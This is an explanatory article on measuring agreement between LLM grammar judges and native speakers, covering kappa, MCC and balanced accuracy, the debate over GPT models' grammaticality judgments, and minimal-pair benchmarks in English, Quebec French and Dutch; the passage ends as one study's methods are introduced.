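# How well LLM judges agree with native speakers on which sentences contain errors, and where they disagree

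## Sentence labels and measures of agreement

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text and writes text in reply to instructions in ordinary language. Its output may be accurate and helpful but still contain language errors, such as a wrong case ending, a verb that does not agree with its subject, or an idiom translated word for word from English. Researchers who build these models, especially for languages other than English, want to know how often such errors occur. Having native speakers check every sentence is slow and expensive, so researchers often prompt a second LLM to decide which sentences contain an error, and ask native speakers to label only a sample of the same sentences. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how far the LLM's labels can replace those of native speakers.

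The LLM judge is a prompted model, and the annotators are native speakers. Each labels every sentence as correct or incorrect. Flagging a sentence means marking it as containing an error.

### Why sentences, and why native speakers

Many standard tests of LLMs are multiple-choice, so a model that writes clumsy Finnish can score as well as one that writes good Finnish. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a study of training text machine-translated into 36 languages, encountered this problem. The researchers gave models the openings of 100 sentences in each of five languages and had an LLM, DeepSeek V3.1, compare each continuation with one from a baseline model. These comparisons showed differences between translation programs that were less visible in the multiple-choice scores.

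That check ranks one continuation against another, whereas a sentence can be labeled on its own. The labels also give an easily understood figure, the share of a model's sentences that contain an error. Sentences are a practical unit because a whole page would get the same label for one error as for twenty, while labeling individual words requires annotators to agree first on where each error begins and ends. However, a sentence label doesn't show how many errors the sentence has, and it can miss errors that only show across sentences, such as a pronoun of the wrong gender.

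In *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) ask the judge to answer yes or no, in one word, to "Are there any grammar or spelling issues with the following", followed by the name of the language and the sentence. They mention spelling because some errors could count as either kind, and a model might otherwise not answer "yes" to an error it classed as spelling. Each sentence is sent in a separate request, without examples. They point out that a one-word answer doesn't show why the model gave it. A judge can flag an incorrect sentence because of a comma that is actually correct, and the label still counts as right.

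Researchers check an LLM judge's labels against native speakers' because the labels can't be assumed to be accurate. Burkert and colleagues note that an LLM that writes fluent Finnish may still accept a wrong suffix that a child would correct. A judge's mistakes can also change a study's conclusions. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, using scores on a scale instead of correct/incorrect labels. The judges' grammar scores correlated moderately with the speakers' (a rank correlation of 0.462, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation for correctness of language was 0.162, too weak to distinguish from chance, and the judges ranked one model above another that the speakers preferred.

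Having people check every sentence takes too long for a large dataset. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish each needed six hours to verify the labels on names and dates in 500 sentences. That task differs from finding language errors, but at the same pace one person would need 1,200 hours to check 100,000 sentences.

### Three standards of correctness

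"Does this sentence contain an error?" sounds like one question. Annotators can hear at least three in it, depending on the standard they apply. Take this constructed sentence:

> If it was warmer, I would swim with pleasure.

The *prescriptive standard* is the set of rules that a language authority or reference grammar lays down. The sentence is incorrect under the rules of formal American English, because an imagined condition takes "were", not "was". Burkert and colleagues use this rule in their English items. They told the linguists who wrote their sentences to include only errors that are indisputable according to such authorities, which excluded matters of style and contested usages.

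*Acceptability* is how natural a sentence sounds to speakers, regardless of whether it follows prescriptive grammar rules. For example, many English speakers say "if it was warmer" rather than "if it were warmer", and most would probably accept it. Acceptability comes in degrees, so a yes/no label forces annotators to choose a cutoff, and careful annotators can choose different ones.

*Fluency* is a wider notion. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), a study of Norwegian, defines fluent text as natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it. The example also does badly on fluency, because of its ending. "Swim with pleasure" breaks no rule, but it reads like a translation; a native speaker would more likely write "I'd love to swim". The line between fluency and acceptability is not sharp, since a strict annotator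 might mark the phrase down for acceptability too.

The strict grammarian and the fluency rater both call the sentence incorrect, but for unrelated reasons, while the ordinary speaker calls it correct. A table of labels would record the first two as agreeing.

Studies differ in whether they score grammaticality and naturalness separately. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) had three native English speakers rate test sentences from 1 to 5 for grammatical correctness and, separately, for how natural they sounded to a native speaker. The averages were close, at 4.63 for correctness and 4.53 for naturalness. The Finnish scoring guide in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) combines both on one four-level scale. Its third level covers occasional wrong inflections, awkward word choices and phrases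 that look like literal translations. A judge that misses wrong endings could therefore differ from these scores by the same amount as one that misses literally translated idioms.

If the judge's prompt asks about grammar while the annotators mark whatever sounds odd, some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. No formula can later separate this disagreement from the judge's real mistakes.

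### The four-cell table

Suppose a model has written 200 sentences. Native speakers mark 20 of them incorrect. The judge flags 16, and the native speakers agree with 10 of those flags. Every sentence then falls into one of four cells:

| | Humans: incorrect | Humans: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 10 (true positives, TP) | 6 (false positives, FP) | 16 |
| **Judge does not flag** | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 174 (true negatives, TN) | 184 |
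| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

"Positive" just means that the judge found an error, and "true" that the humans agree with the judge. Four simple measures come straight from the cells:

- **Raw agreement**, also known as accuracy, is the share of sentences with the same label from both sides: (TP + TN) / all = 184/200 = 92%.
- **Recall** is the share of humanly incorrect sentences that the judge flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 10/20 = 0.50.
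- **Specificity** is the share of humanly correct sentences that the judge leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 174/180 = 0.967.
- **Precision** is the share of the judge's flags that humans confirm: TP / (TP + FP) = 10/16 = 0.625.

The judge's 92% raw agreement with the native speakers overstates how well it detects errors, since it missed half of them. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the speakers on all 180 correct sentences and reach 90%, only two percentage points lower. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of LLM judges in general in *Balanced Accuracy*, noting that when one label is rare, a judge can score well by always giving the common one.

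**Cohen's kappa** tries to repair this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. Two annotators who both call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time even if they never read a word. To get the chance agreement, multiply the two shares of "incorrect", multiply the two shares of "correct", and add the results. The judge flags 8% of the sentences and the humans 10%, so

chance agreement = 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836.

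Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.51.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that never flags a sentence has a chance agreement of 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

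The **Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)** gets to a similar place by another road. The biochemist B. W. Matthews introduced it for predictions of protein structure. Write 1 for every "incorrect" and 0 for every "correct", once for the judge and once for the humans, and MCC is the ordinary correlation between the two columns, as *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* shows. In terms of the cells:

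MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the example, MCC is (10 × 174 − 6 × 10) / √(16 × 20 × 180 × 184) = 1,680 / 3,256 ≈ 0.52. MCC ranges from −1, when every label is the reverse of the human one, to 1, when every label matches, with 0 at chance. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because a high value requires good results in all four cells. For the judge that never flags a sentence, the formula divides by zero, so Burkert and colleagues follow the usual convention and set MCC to 0.

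The F1 score in that title combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 20/36 ≈ 0.56 here. It leaves out the true negatives, so it would be the same if the native speakers had correctly marked 1,740 sentences as error-free instead of 174.

### What happens when errors are rarer

Suppose a better text has 2,000 sentences but still only 20 incorrect ones, an error rate of 1% instead of 10%. The same judge, still with a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.967, finds 10 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 66 of the 1,980 correct sentences.

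| Measure | 200 sentences, 20 incorrect | Same 200, judge never flags | 2,000 sentences, 20 incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 90% | 96.2% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.967 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Precision | 0.625 | undefined | 0.13 |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0 (by convention) | 0.24 |
| Share of sentences flagged | 8% | 0% | 3.8% |

Raw agreement rises, precision drops sharply, and kappa and MCC both fall by more than half, although the judge has not changed. Only recall and specificity stay the same, because each is calculated from a single column of the four-cell table.

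The last row matters for anyone who wants to use the judge to estimate an error rate. The judge under-flags on the first text, marking 8% of sentences against the humans' 10%, and over-flags on the second, marking 3.8% against 1%. With this recall and specificity, it would mark the same share as the humans if one sentence in 16 were incorrect. Whether a judge over-flags therefore depends on the text as well as the judge, and may change with the next model's output.

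Real annotators show the same effect. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents CALQUE, a set of sentence pairs in seven languages. In each pair, one sentence uses the language's own construction and the other borrows a foreign one, as the paper's title does in English. Native speakers said which sentence they preferred and how strongly, so the labels record preferences, not whether each sentence is correct. A second annotator in each language also judged 50 pairs. The researchers measured agreement on whether the speaker strongly preferred the native construction, and separately on whether the speaker preferred it at all. Across the seven languages, raw agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 and kappa from 0.43 to 0.93.

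Three of their comparisons have a raw agreement of 0.86 (43 of 50 pairs). A fourth uses a control set of Japanese sentences that borrow constructions from languages other than English. The last column gives chance agreement, calculated by rearranging the kappa formula.

| Comparison in CALQUE | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, any preference | 0.86 | 0.451 | 0.75 |
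| Japanese, any preference | 0.86 | 0.610 | 0.64 |
| Japanese control, strong preference | 0.86 | 0.703 | 0.53 |
| Japanese control, any preference | 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.70 |

The more uneven the labels, the more agreement chance would produce, and the lower kappa is for the same 43 pairs. The zero in the bottom row results from how the set was built. Its first annotator had picked only items where the native construction wins, and so gave the same answer every time, like the judge that never flags. Kappa could not have been above zero, however carefully the second annotator read.

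The gap between percentage agreement and kappa is even wider in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026). Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided which dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the dogs passed, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They advise against comparing kappas between studies where the labels are not equally common, and suggest reporting agreement on each label separately to show which label has lower agreement. For the vets, agreement was 94% on "breed" and 22% on "do not breed".

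What to do about all this is a matter of dispute. Collot and colleagues would drop kappa for evaluating judges. They want a measure that does not move with the share of errors, and propose *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity. In the example it is 0.73 for both texts, and 0.50 for the judge that never flags. Their main argument concerns comparisons between models. A judge shrinks the true difference in error rates by a factor of recall + specificity − 1, a quantity with the name Youden's J. Here the factor is 0.467. If one model makes errors in 10% of its sentences and another in 20%, the judge will flag about 8% and 12.7%, so a gap of ten points looks like one of less than five. (Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's recall and specificity.)

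This is convincing for ranking models, provided the judge is equally good on both models' text, but less so for other uses. Collot and colleagues describe two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 items of which 8.3% were violations. Balanced accuracy is higher for the first judge, with recall 0.76 and specificity 0.85, than for the second, with 0.57 and 0.92. But the first judge's precision is lower, at 0.32 against 0.41. Somebody who plans to delete every flagged sentence from a training set, or send each one to a paid proofreader, might sensibly choose the second. Since all of these measures are calculated from the same four numbers, it is safest for a study to report all four.

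Collot and colleagues' second objection to kappa is that it measures consistency between two annotators, whereas a judge should be measured against the truth. For language errors, this somewhat begs the question, because the "truth" is what some native speakers said, and others might have said something else.

### Agreement between humans as a yardstick

Whether 92% and a kappa of 0.51 are good results depends on how well two people would agree on the same sentences. If a second native speaker labels the 200 sentences, marks 20 as incorrect, and shares 18 of them with the first, the two speakers agree on 98%, with a kappa of 0.89, and the judge is clearly the weaker annotator. If the second speaker instead finds only 10 of the first speaker's 20 and marks 6 others, the judge agrees with the first speaker as well as another person does. The task is then the more urgent problem, because the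 instructions may be vague or the sentences may be borderline.

Even professional annotators can disagree with each other often. In *METC* (2026), a study of software that names the type of each grammar correction, LLM judges and professional annotators assessed whether the type was right, which is a narrower task than labelling sentences. The LLM judges agreed with the annotators on 62.3% to 70.9% of verdicts, while the annotators agreed with each other on only 65.1% in English and 64.2% in German. Despite this similar level of agreement, the professionals ranked the new English software slightly below an older tool, and both LLM judges ranked it slightly above.

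Native speakers seem to disagree somewhat less about fluency. Samuel and colleagues had five native speakers of Norwegian compare 300 pairs of model responses. Excluding ties, individual annotators matched the consensus in 83.2% of cases. An automatic scorer, trained by the researchers for this purpose rather than prompted as a judge, matched it in 85.5%. A consensus reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a scorer without those quirks can match it more often than most annotators do, even if it is no better at judging Norwegian.

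People and the LLM judge should have the same task for the comparison to be fair. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, two Luxembourgish speakers worked from the same prompt as the LLMs. They agreed on 414 of 500 sentences (83%, kappa 0.66), then discussed each disagreement to settle on a final label. It was good that they labelled the sentences before conferring, because otherwise their agreement would have reflected how well they negotiate.

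A measure of agreement can also be too easy to score well on. Ma and Miyao decided against kappa because nearly all their sentences had high scores, and instead counted two ratings as agreeing when they differed by at most one point out of five. By this measure, agreement on grammar was 99.8%. The average rating was 4.63 with hardly any spread, so agreement was almost bound to be high whether or not the raters would have spotted the same errors. In the 200-sentence example, the equivalent would be finding that two annotators agree on the 180 correct sentences without checking whether they agree on the other 20. A judge that scores higher than a human can have the same problem. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had LLMs choose the better sentence in English pairs. The models matched the human majority in 94% to 95% of cases, against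 87% for a single person, but identified at most a fifth of the pairs whose intended answer the humans had rejected.

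## English constructions on which models, linguists and ordinary speakers disagree

The labels in a grammar test usually come from linguists, and other speakers don't always agree with them. An LLM judge can therefore score badly by agreeing with ordinary speakers. Much of the debate about this started in 2023 and concerns 80 English sentences. The models involved are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how 2026 models perform, but the arguments about how to score models still apply.

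### Eighty sentences, mostly answered "yes"

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested eight constructions, each with five sentences that follow a rule of English and five that break it. Any proofreader knows some of the rules, such as subject-verb agreement. Others, such as those for center embedding, rarely come up outside linguistics. In center embedding, one clause sits inside a second, which sits inside a third, as in the constructed example "The book that the boy who the dog chased dropped was wet." Leaving out "dropped" makes the sentence ungrammatical, though many readers won't notice.

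Between November 2022 and February 2023, the researchers asked three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT) ten times about each sentence: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Eighty native speakers answered the same question, ten for each construction.

The models' answers matched the researchers' labels 57.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, although "yes" was right for only half the sentences. Because of this even split, accuracy and the share of yeses are enough to calculate recall and specificity against the researchers' labels. Recall is accuracy minus the share of yeses plus 0.5, and specificity is accuracy plus the share of yeses minus 0.5.

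| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The models' accuracies are within four points of one another, but the models make different kinds of mistakes. text-davinci-003 accepted nearly every sentence and missed about five errors in six. text-davinci-002 caught half of the errors but also flagged 31% of the correct sentences. The test set is split evenly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy and wouldn't distinguish the models either. The native speakers did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

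The models also changed their answers when asked about the same sentence ten times, and on average about two of the ten went against the majority. Taking the majority answer, a common remedy for this, would have made the under-flagging worse because it would have raised the share of yeses to 85%.

In this prompt, "yes" means that the sentence is fine, whereas in the M-GATE prompt it means that the sentence has an error. A model that tends to output "yes" would therefore flag too few sentences with this prompt and too many with the M-GATE prompt.

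### The same sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests both whether a model has learned the rule and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. To test only whether a model has learned the rule, they wrote a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences that differed only in the feature at issue. They compared the probabilities that the two davinci models assign to the sentences in each minimal pair.

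A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For seven of the eight constructions, the models assigned the grammatical version the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs. The exception was center embedding, which native speakers had also done badly on. Only 47.1% of their answers matched the labels.

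Hu and colleagues took their human judgments from the original 80 speakers and compared them with the surprisal differences. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the fewer speakers had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. These correlations are strong, but probably partly because both measures separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They don't by themselves show that the probabilities reflect finer differences, such as which of two ungrammatical sentences sounds worse.

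Hu and colleagues used the same human data to argue against the labels. Speakers split into two groups on sentences with "themselves", one that agreed with the labels and one that accepted every sentence. The sentences labeled ungrammatical all used "themselves" for one person, which is normal for people who use singular "they". Speakers also disagreed about adverb order. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" is labeled ungrammatical, but Hu and colleagues report that 43% of participants accepted sentences like it. (Only ten people saw the adverb sentences, so the 43% is presumably an average over their repeated answers.) A majority vote would have kept the label, but a single annotator could easily have given the opposite one.

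The speakers and the models had also been given different instructions. The speakers had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the speakers' instructions, text-davinci-003's bias towards "yes" disappeared, but its accuracy stayed near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, matched the labels more often than the speakers did.

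*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) questioned how Hu and colleagues had scored the replies. For example, they had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a verdict of "correct" because of its final letter. The complaint is fair, but GPT-4's good result doesn't depend on the disputed scoring. The original researchers tested GPT-4 themselves in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025), using their own wording and four of the constructions that had given earlier models the most trouble. GPT-4 matched 80.3% of the labels, and the speakers matched 76.1%.

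GPT-4 did better than the speakers only on the grammatical sentences, judging 93.5% of them correctly. That implies a recall of about 0.67, which is well above the older models' recall but below the speakers'. The sentences were online before GPT-4 was tested, so they may have been in its training data.

### Verdicts and sentence probabilities

The larger disagreement was about whether probabilities are a fair test. Leivada and colleagues pointed out that speakers can judge a sentence on its own. They reasoned that if probability reflects grammar, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they found in Hu and colleagues' data sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, which is hardly better than the models' own answers.

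Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why no good probability cutoff separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

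Their model can be simplified as follows. Let P(m) be the probability that a writer wants to express message m, ε the probability of making an error while doing so, and K the number of different errors possible. Then, approximately,

P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one error) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

The two sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, so the correct one is K/ε times as probable as the incorrect one, where K is the number of possible errors and ε is the rate at which writers make them. If writers make an error once in 100 sentences and there are ten possible errors, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable. But if the incorrect sentence expresses a different message that is 10,000 times as common, it is ten times as probable as the correct one. The researchers tested their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese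 and found, as they expected, that probability separated correct sentences from incorrect ones poorly.

The overlap that Leivada and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that the models hadn't learned the grammar, but it does mean that probabilities are of little use for labeling generated text one sentence at a time. Using minimal pairs would require a corrected version of every sentence, and a researcher who had those would already know where the errors were.

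An LLM judge gives a verdict in reply to a prompt instead of reporting these probabilities. Before the dispute began, Hu and Levy (2023) had compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the direct method checks which sentence has the higher probability. The prompted method gives the model each sentence with the question "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and checks whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable reply.

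Hu and Levy compared the direct method with prompting on 735 pairs, using three OpenAI models and three versions of Google's Flan-T5. The direct method was almost always at least as accurate, but its task was easier because it compared two sentences while the prompt showed only one. Putting both sentences in the prompt raised the accuracy of every model that had been doing better than chance. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule.

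*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the probabilities that 21 open models assigned to 1,048 sentence pairs with the models' answers to eight different prompts. Both methods were accurate, but they tended to fail on different pairs, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25. A judge's verdict is therefore more than a noisier version of the probabilities. Probabilities gave better results for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while prompting gave better results for larger ones.

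They also found that a model's verdicts predicted its own sentence probabilities only about as well as they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Researchers therefore can't tell how good a judge a model is from its sentence probabilities, even when the company that runs it makes them available.

The 2023 result is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use these models as judges. Although text-davinci-003 did almost perfectly on most of the pairs, it accepted five out of six ungrammatical sentences when asked about them. Hu and colleagues showed that it had still learned most of the rules, which matters a great deal for theories of language but doesn't make its judgments more accurate.

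### ChatGPT, linguists and laypeople

Eighty sentences on eight constructions is a small and rather odd sample of English. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, used a much wider one, which the linguist Jon Sprouse and his colleagues had built from 148 contrasts in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Each contrast pairs a type of sentence that linguists call grammatical with one they call ungrammatical or marginal. Sprouse and his colleagues had also collected judgments of the sentences from 936 people. Qiu and colleagues gave the same 2,355 sentences to the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, telling it to act as a linguist and repeating each item 50 times.

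In the first of the three tasks, ChatGPT scored each sentence against a reference sentence worth 100 points. In the second it rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and in the third it chose the better sentence of a pair. None of the tasks asked it to label sentences correct or incorrect. ChatGPT counted as agreeing with the linguists on a contrast if it favored the sentence type they consider grammatical by a statistically significant margin. The ranges in the table come from different significance tests.

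| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and laypeople | Contrasts where ChatGPT matched linguists | Contrasts where laypeople matched linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a reference | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choice between two sentences | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

In the third task, ChatGPT agreed with the linguists on 131 of 148 contrasts (89%), compared with 91% for laypeople. Of the other 17 contrasts, six were significantly reversed, nine leaned the wrong way without reaching significance, and two leaned the right way. Qiu and colleagues describe all 17 as cases where ChatGPT took the ungrammatical sentences for grammatical and the reverse, which overstates their results. ChatGPT clearly contradicted the linguists on only the six reversed contrasts (4%), and laypeople did so on two (1.4%).

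The low correlation in the third task is partly due to a few pairs on which people did far better than ChatGPT. In each pair below, more than 90% of people chose the grammatical sentence, while ChatGPT chose the ungrammatical one more than 90% of the time.

| ChatGPT's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|
| Who asked who the hell out? | Who the hell asked who out? |
| A cuter surfer than my husband came along the beach. | A surfer cuter than my husband came along the beach. |
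| The teacher spoke together after class. | The teacher and principal spoke together after class. |
| There has been considered a man sick. | There has been a man considered sick. |
| They knew and we saw Mark would skip work. | They knew and we saw that Mark would skip work. |

Qiu and colleagues found no common pattern in these pairs, and some of them wouldn't matter for a judge that labels single sentences. "The teacher spoke together" is wrong because one person can't speak together, so a judge should flag it. "A cuter surfer than my husband" is fine if the husband surfs. Many native speakers would probably also accept the sentence about Mark if they saw it alone.

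ChatGPT picked the grammatical sentence about as often as people did overall, 88% of the time compared with 89%. It was more accurate than they were on 457 pairs and less accurate on 168.

### Seven disputed sentences

Another paper from 2023, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues), opened with seven sentences on which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with the researchers' labels, which were not based on human ratings. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to rate the sentences from 1 (fully ungrammatical) to 7 (fully grammatical).

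| Sentence | Label | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | grammatical | 2.08 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | grammatical | 2.19 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria. | ungrammatical | 3.76 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | ungrammatical | 4.85 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | grammatical | 1.44 |
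| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | ungrammatical | 1.71 |

By the researchers' count, the ratings conflict with the labels on six of the seven sentences. The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses a cutoff of 3.5. But the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4, and with that cutoff the rating of the sentence about the village agrees with its label, leaving five conflicts.

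Even the one undisputed agreement is doubtful. The last sentence has no verb for what the nurse did to the doctor, and people rated it low. But they rated the complete sentence above it even lower. They seem to have rejected both because they were unreadable, so the low rating doesn't show that they noticed the missing verb.

Most of these labels are defensible. "The key to the drawers are on the table" breaks a rule that nearly every editor and teacher would enforce, and people who let it pass have probably matched the verb to the nearest noun. The sentence about Russia sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares. An LLM judge that flags either sentence disagrees with the average rating but is right by any prescriptive standard. The label on "Dogs dogs dog dogs" looks wrong, however, because the sentence lacks a second verb. The five-word version, "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", is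 grammatical if read as "dogs that dogs dog also dog dogs". Flagging either version in generated text would still help the user.

Labelling singular "themselves" as an error is faulty because speakers differ on whether it is grammatical. One test sentence in the 2025 follow-up by Dentella and colleagues begins "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves". Speakers who use singular "they" haven't overlooked anything when they accept this, and they wouldn't change their minds if reminded that there is only one foreman. Someone who accepted "the key to the cabinets are" probably would change their mind if reminded that there is only one key.

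Labels can also be too lenient. Dentella and colleagues concede that sticklers would want "whom" instead of "who" in one sentence they labeled grammatical. An LLM judge that flagged the "who" would lose a point for applying a stricter standard than the researchers did.

Contested labels can change a judge's score a lot. Ten of the 40 ungrammatical sentences in the 2023 test involve "themselves" or adverb order. A judge that flagged only the other 30 would have a recall of 0.75, even if it had found every error that speakers agree on. Contested labels can't explain the older models' low scores, since text-davinci-003 had a recall of 0.17, but they could account for much of the gap between GPT-4 and a perfect score on similar material.

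A prompt can also tell the judge which standard to use. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences of the same seven types, in case the originals had been in the training data, and had GPT-4o rate them. With a neutral prompt, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60, which is too weak to rule out chance with only seven sentences. When they told it to answer as a "usage-based" linguist, one who studies language as people use it, the correlation rose to 0.89. When told to answer as a specialist in formal syntax, it gave judgments that matched five of the seven original labels, as did those of the newer GPT-5.1.

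An LLM judge can still give the wrong verdict when the prompt names the right standard. In the earlier version of the study, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the ratings that professional linguists would give. It gave 7 out of 7 to "The student the teacher the school had hired saw Kelly" and said that the sentence was grammatical, just complex. The sentence lacks a verb, so its "ungrammatical" label was correct despite GPT-4o's rating.

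## Sentence pairs judged by native speakers of English, Quebec French and Dutch

Tang and Qu tested whether LLMs could replace native speakers in checking minimal-pair tests. The developers of these tests usually ask native speakers to confirm that the supposedly better sentence in each pair really is better. An LLM judge that always agreed with the linguists would not reveal where speakers disagree with them, so Tang and Qu measured how much of this disagreement LLM judges miss. They used ready-made pairs rather than generated text, and asked the judges for a preference or a rating rather than a verdict of correct or incorrect.

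### The pairs and the speakers

Comparing an LLM judge with individual speakers requires each speaker's answers, which few developers publish. Tang and Qu found three sets of sentence pairs that include these answers.

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the English set, *BLiMP*, with a program that fills sentence templates from a list of more than 3,000 words. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Some sentences are grammatical but odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". The full set has 1,000 pairs of each of 67 types. About 20 people checked five pairs of each type by choosing the more acceptable sentence. All were in the United States and described themselves as native speakers. Tang and Qu used the 348 pairs in the file of these answers. The file covers 70 types instead of 67, presumably because it includes some that Warstadt and colleagues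 dropped when too few speakers agreed with the labels.

For the French set, *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) took sentences from the website of the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), the public body that advises on correct French in Quebec. The labels therefore follow a prescriptive standard. Twelve students who were native speakers of Quebec French judged every pair. Before starting, they practiced on 15 pairs and heard which kinds of error to watch for. The paper describes 1,761 pairs, but Tang and Qu found 1,711 in the released file and dropped 18 whose two sentences were identical, which left 1,693. (They also had to swap two columns, because the file lists the correct sentences as incorrect and the reverse.)

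Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025) wrote the 756 Dutch pairs by hand as part of *BLiMP-NL*. They collected ratings instead of choices, because a choice between two sentences doesn't show how good or bad either one is. Native speakers read one sentence at a time, imagined someone they knew well saying it, and rated from 1 to 7 how good it sounded. Nobody saw both sentences of a pair. Each grammatical sentence got about 20 ratings and each ungrammatical one about 10.

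In each pair, the intended sentence is the one the developers meant to be acceptable. For English and French, Tang and Qu define a pair's support as the share of speakers who chose the intended sentence. They count the label as rejected if support is half or less, so "rejected" sometimes means only that speakers were evenly split. Speakers rejected the labels of 19 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 French pairs (6.6%). For Dutch, support is the chance that a random rating of the intended sentence is higher than a random rating of the other sentence, after an adjustment for how each person used the scale. By that measure, speakers rejected the labels of 38 pairs (5.0%).

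### LLM judges against panels of speakers

Tang and Qu questioned three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, in two main ways. In forced choice, the judge saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more natural one or, in French, the well-written one. Tang and Qu also took the majority vote of the three judges' choices. In the rating task, the judge scored each sentence from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair always in separate requests. Rating is closer to labeling generated text, where the judge has no second version to compare with.

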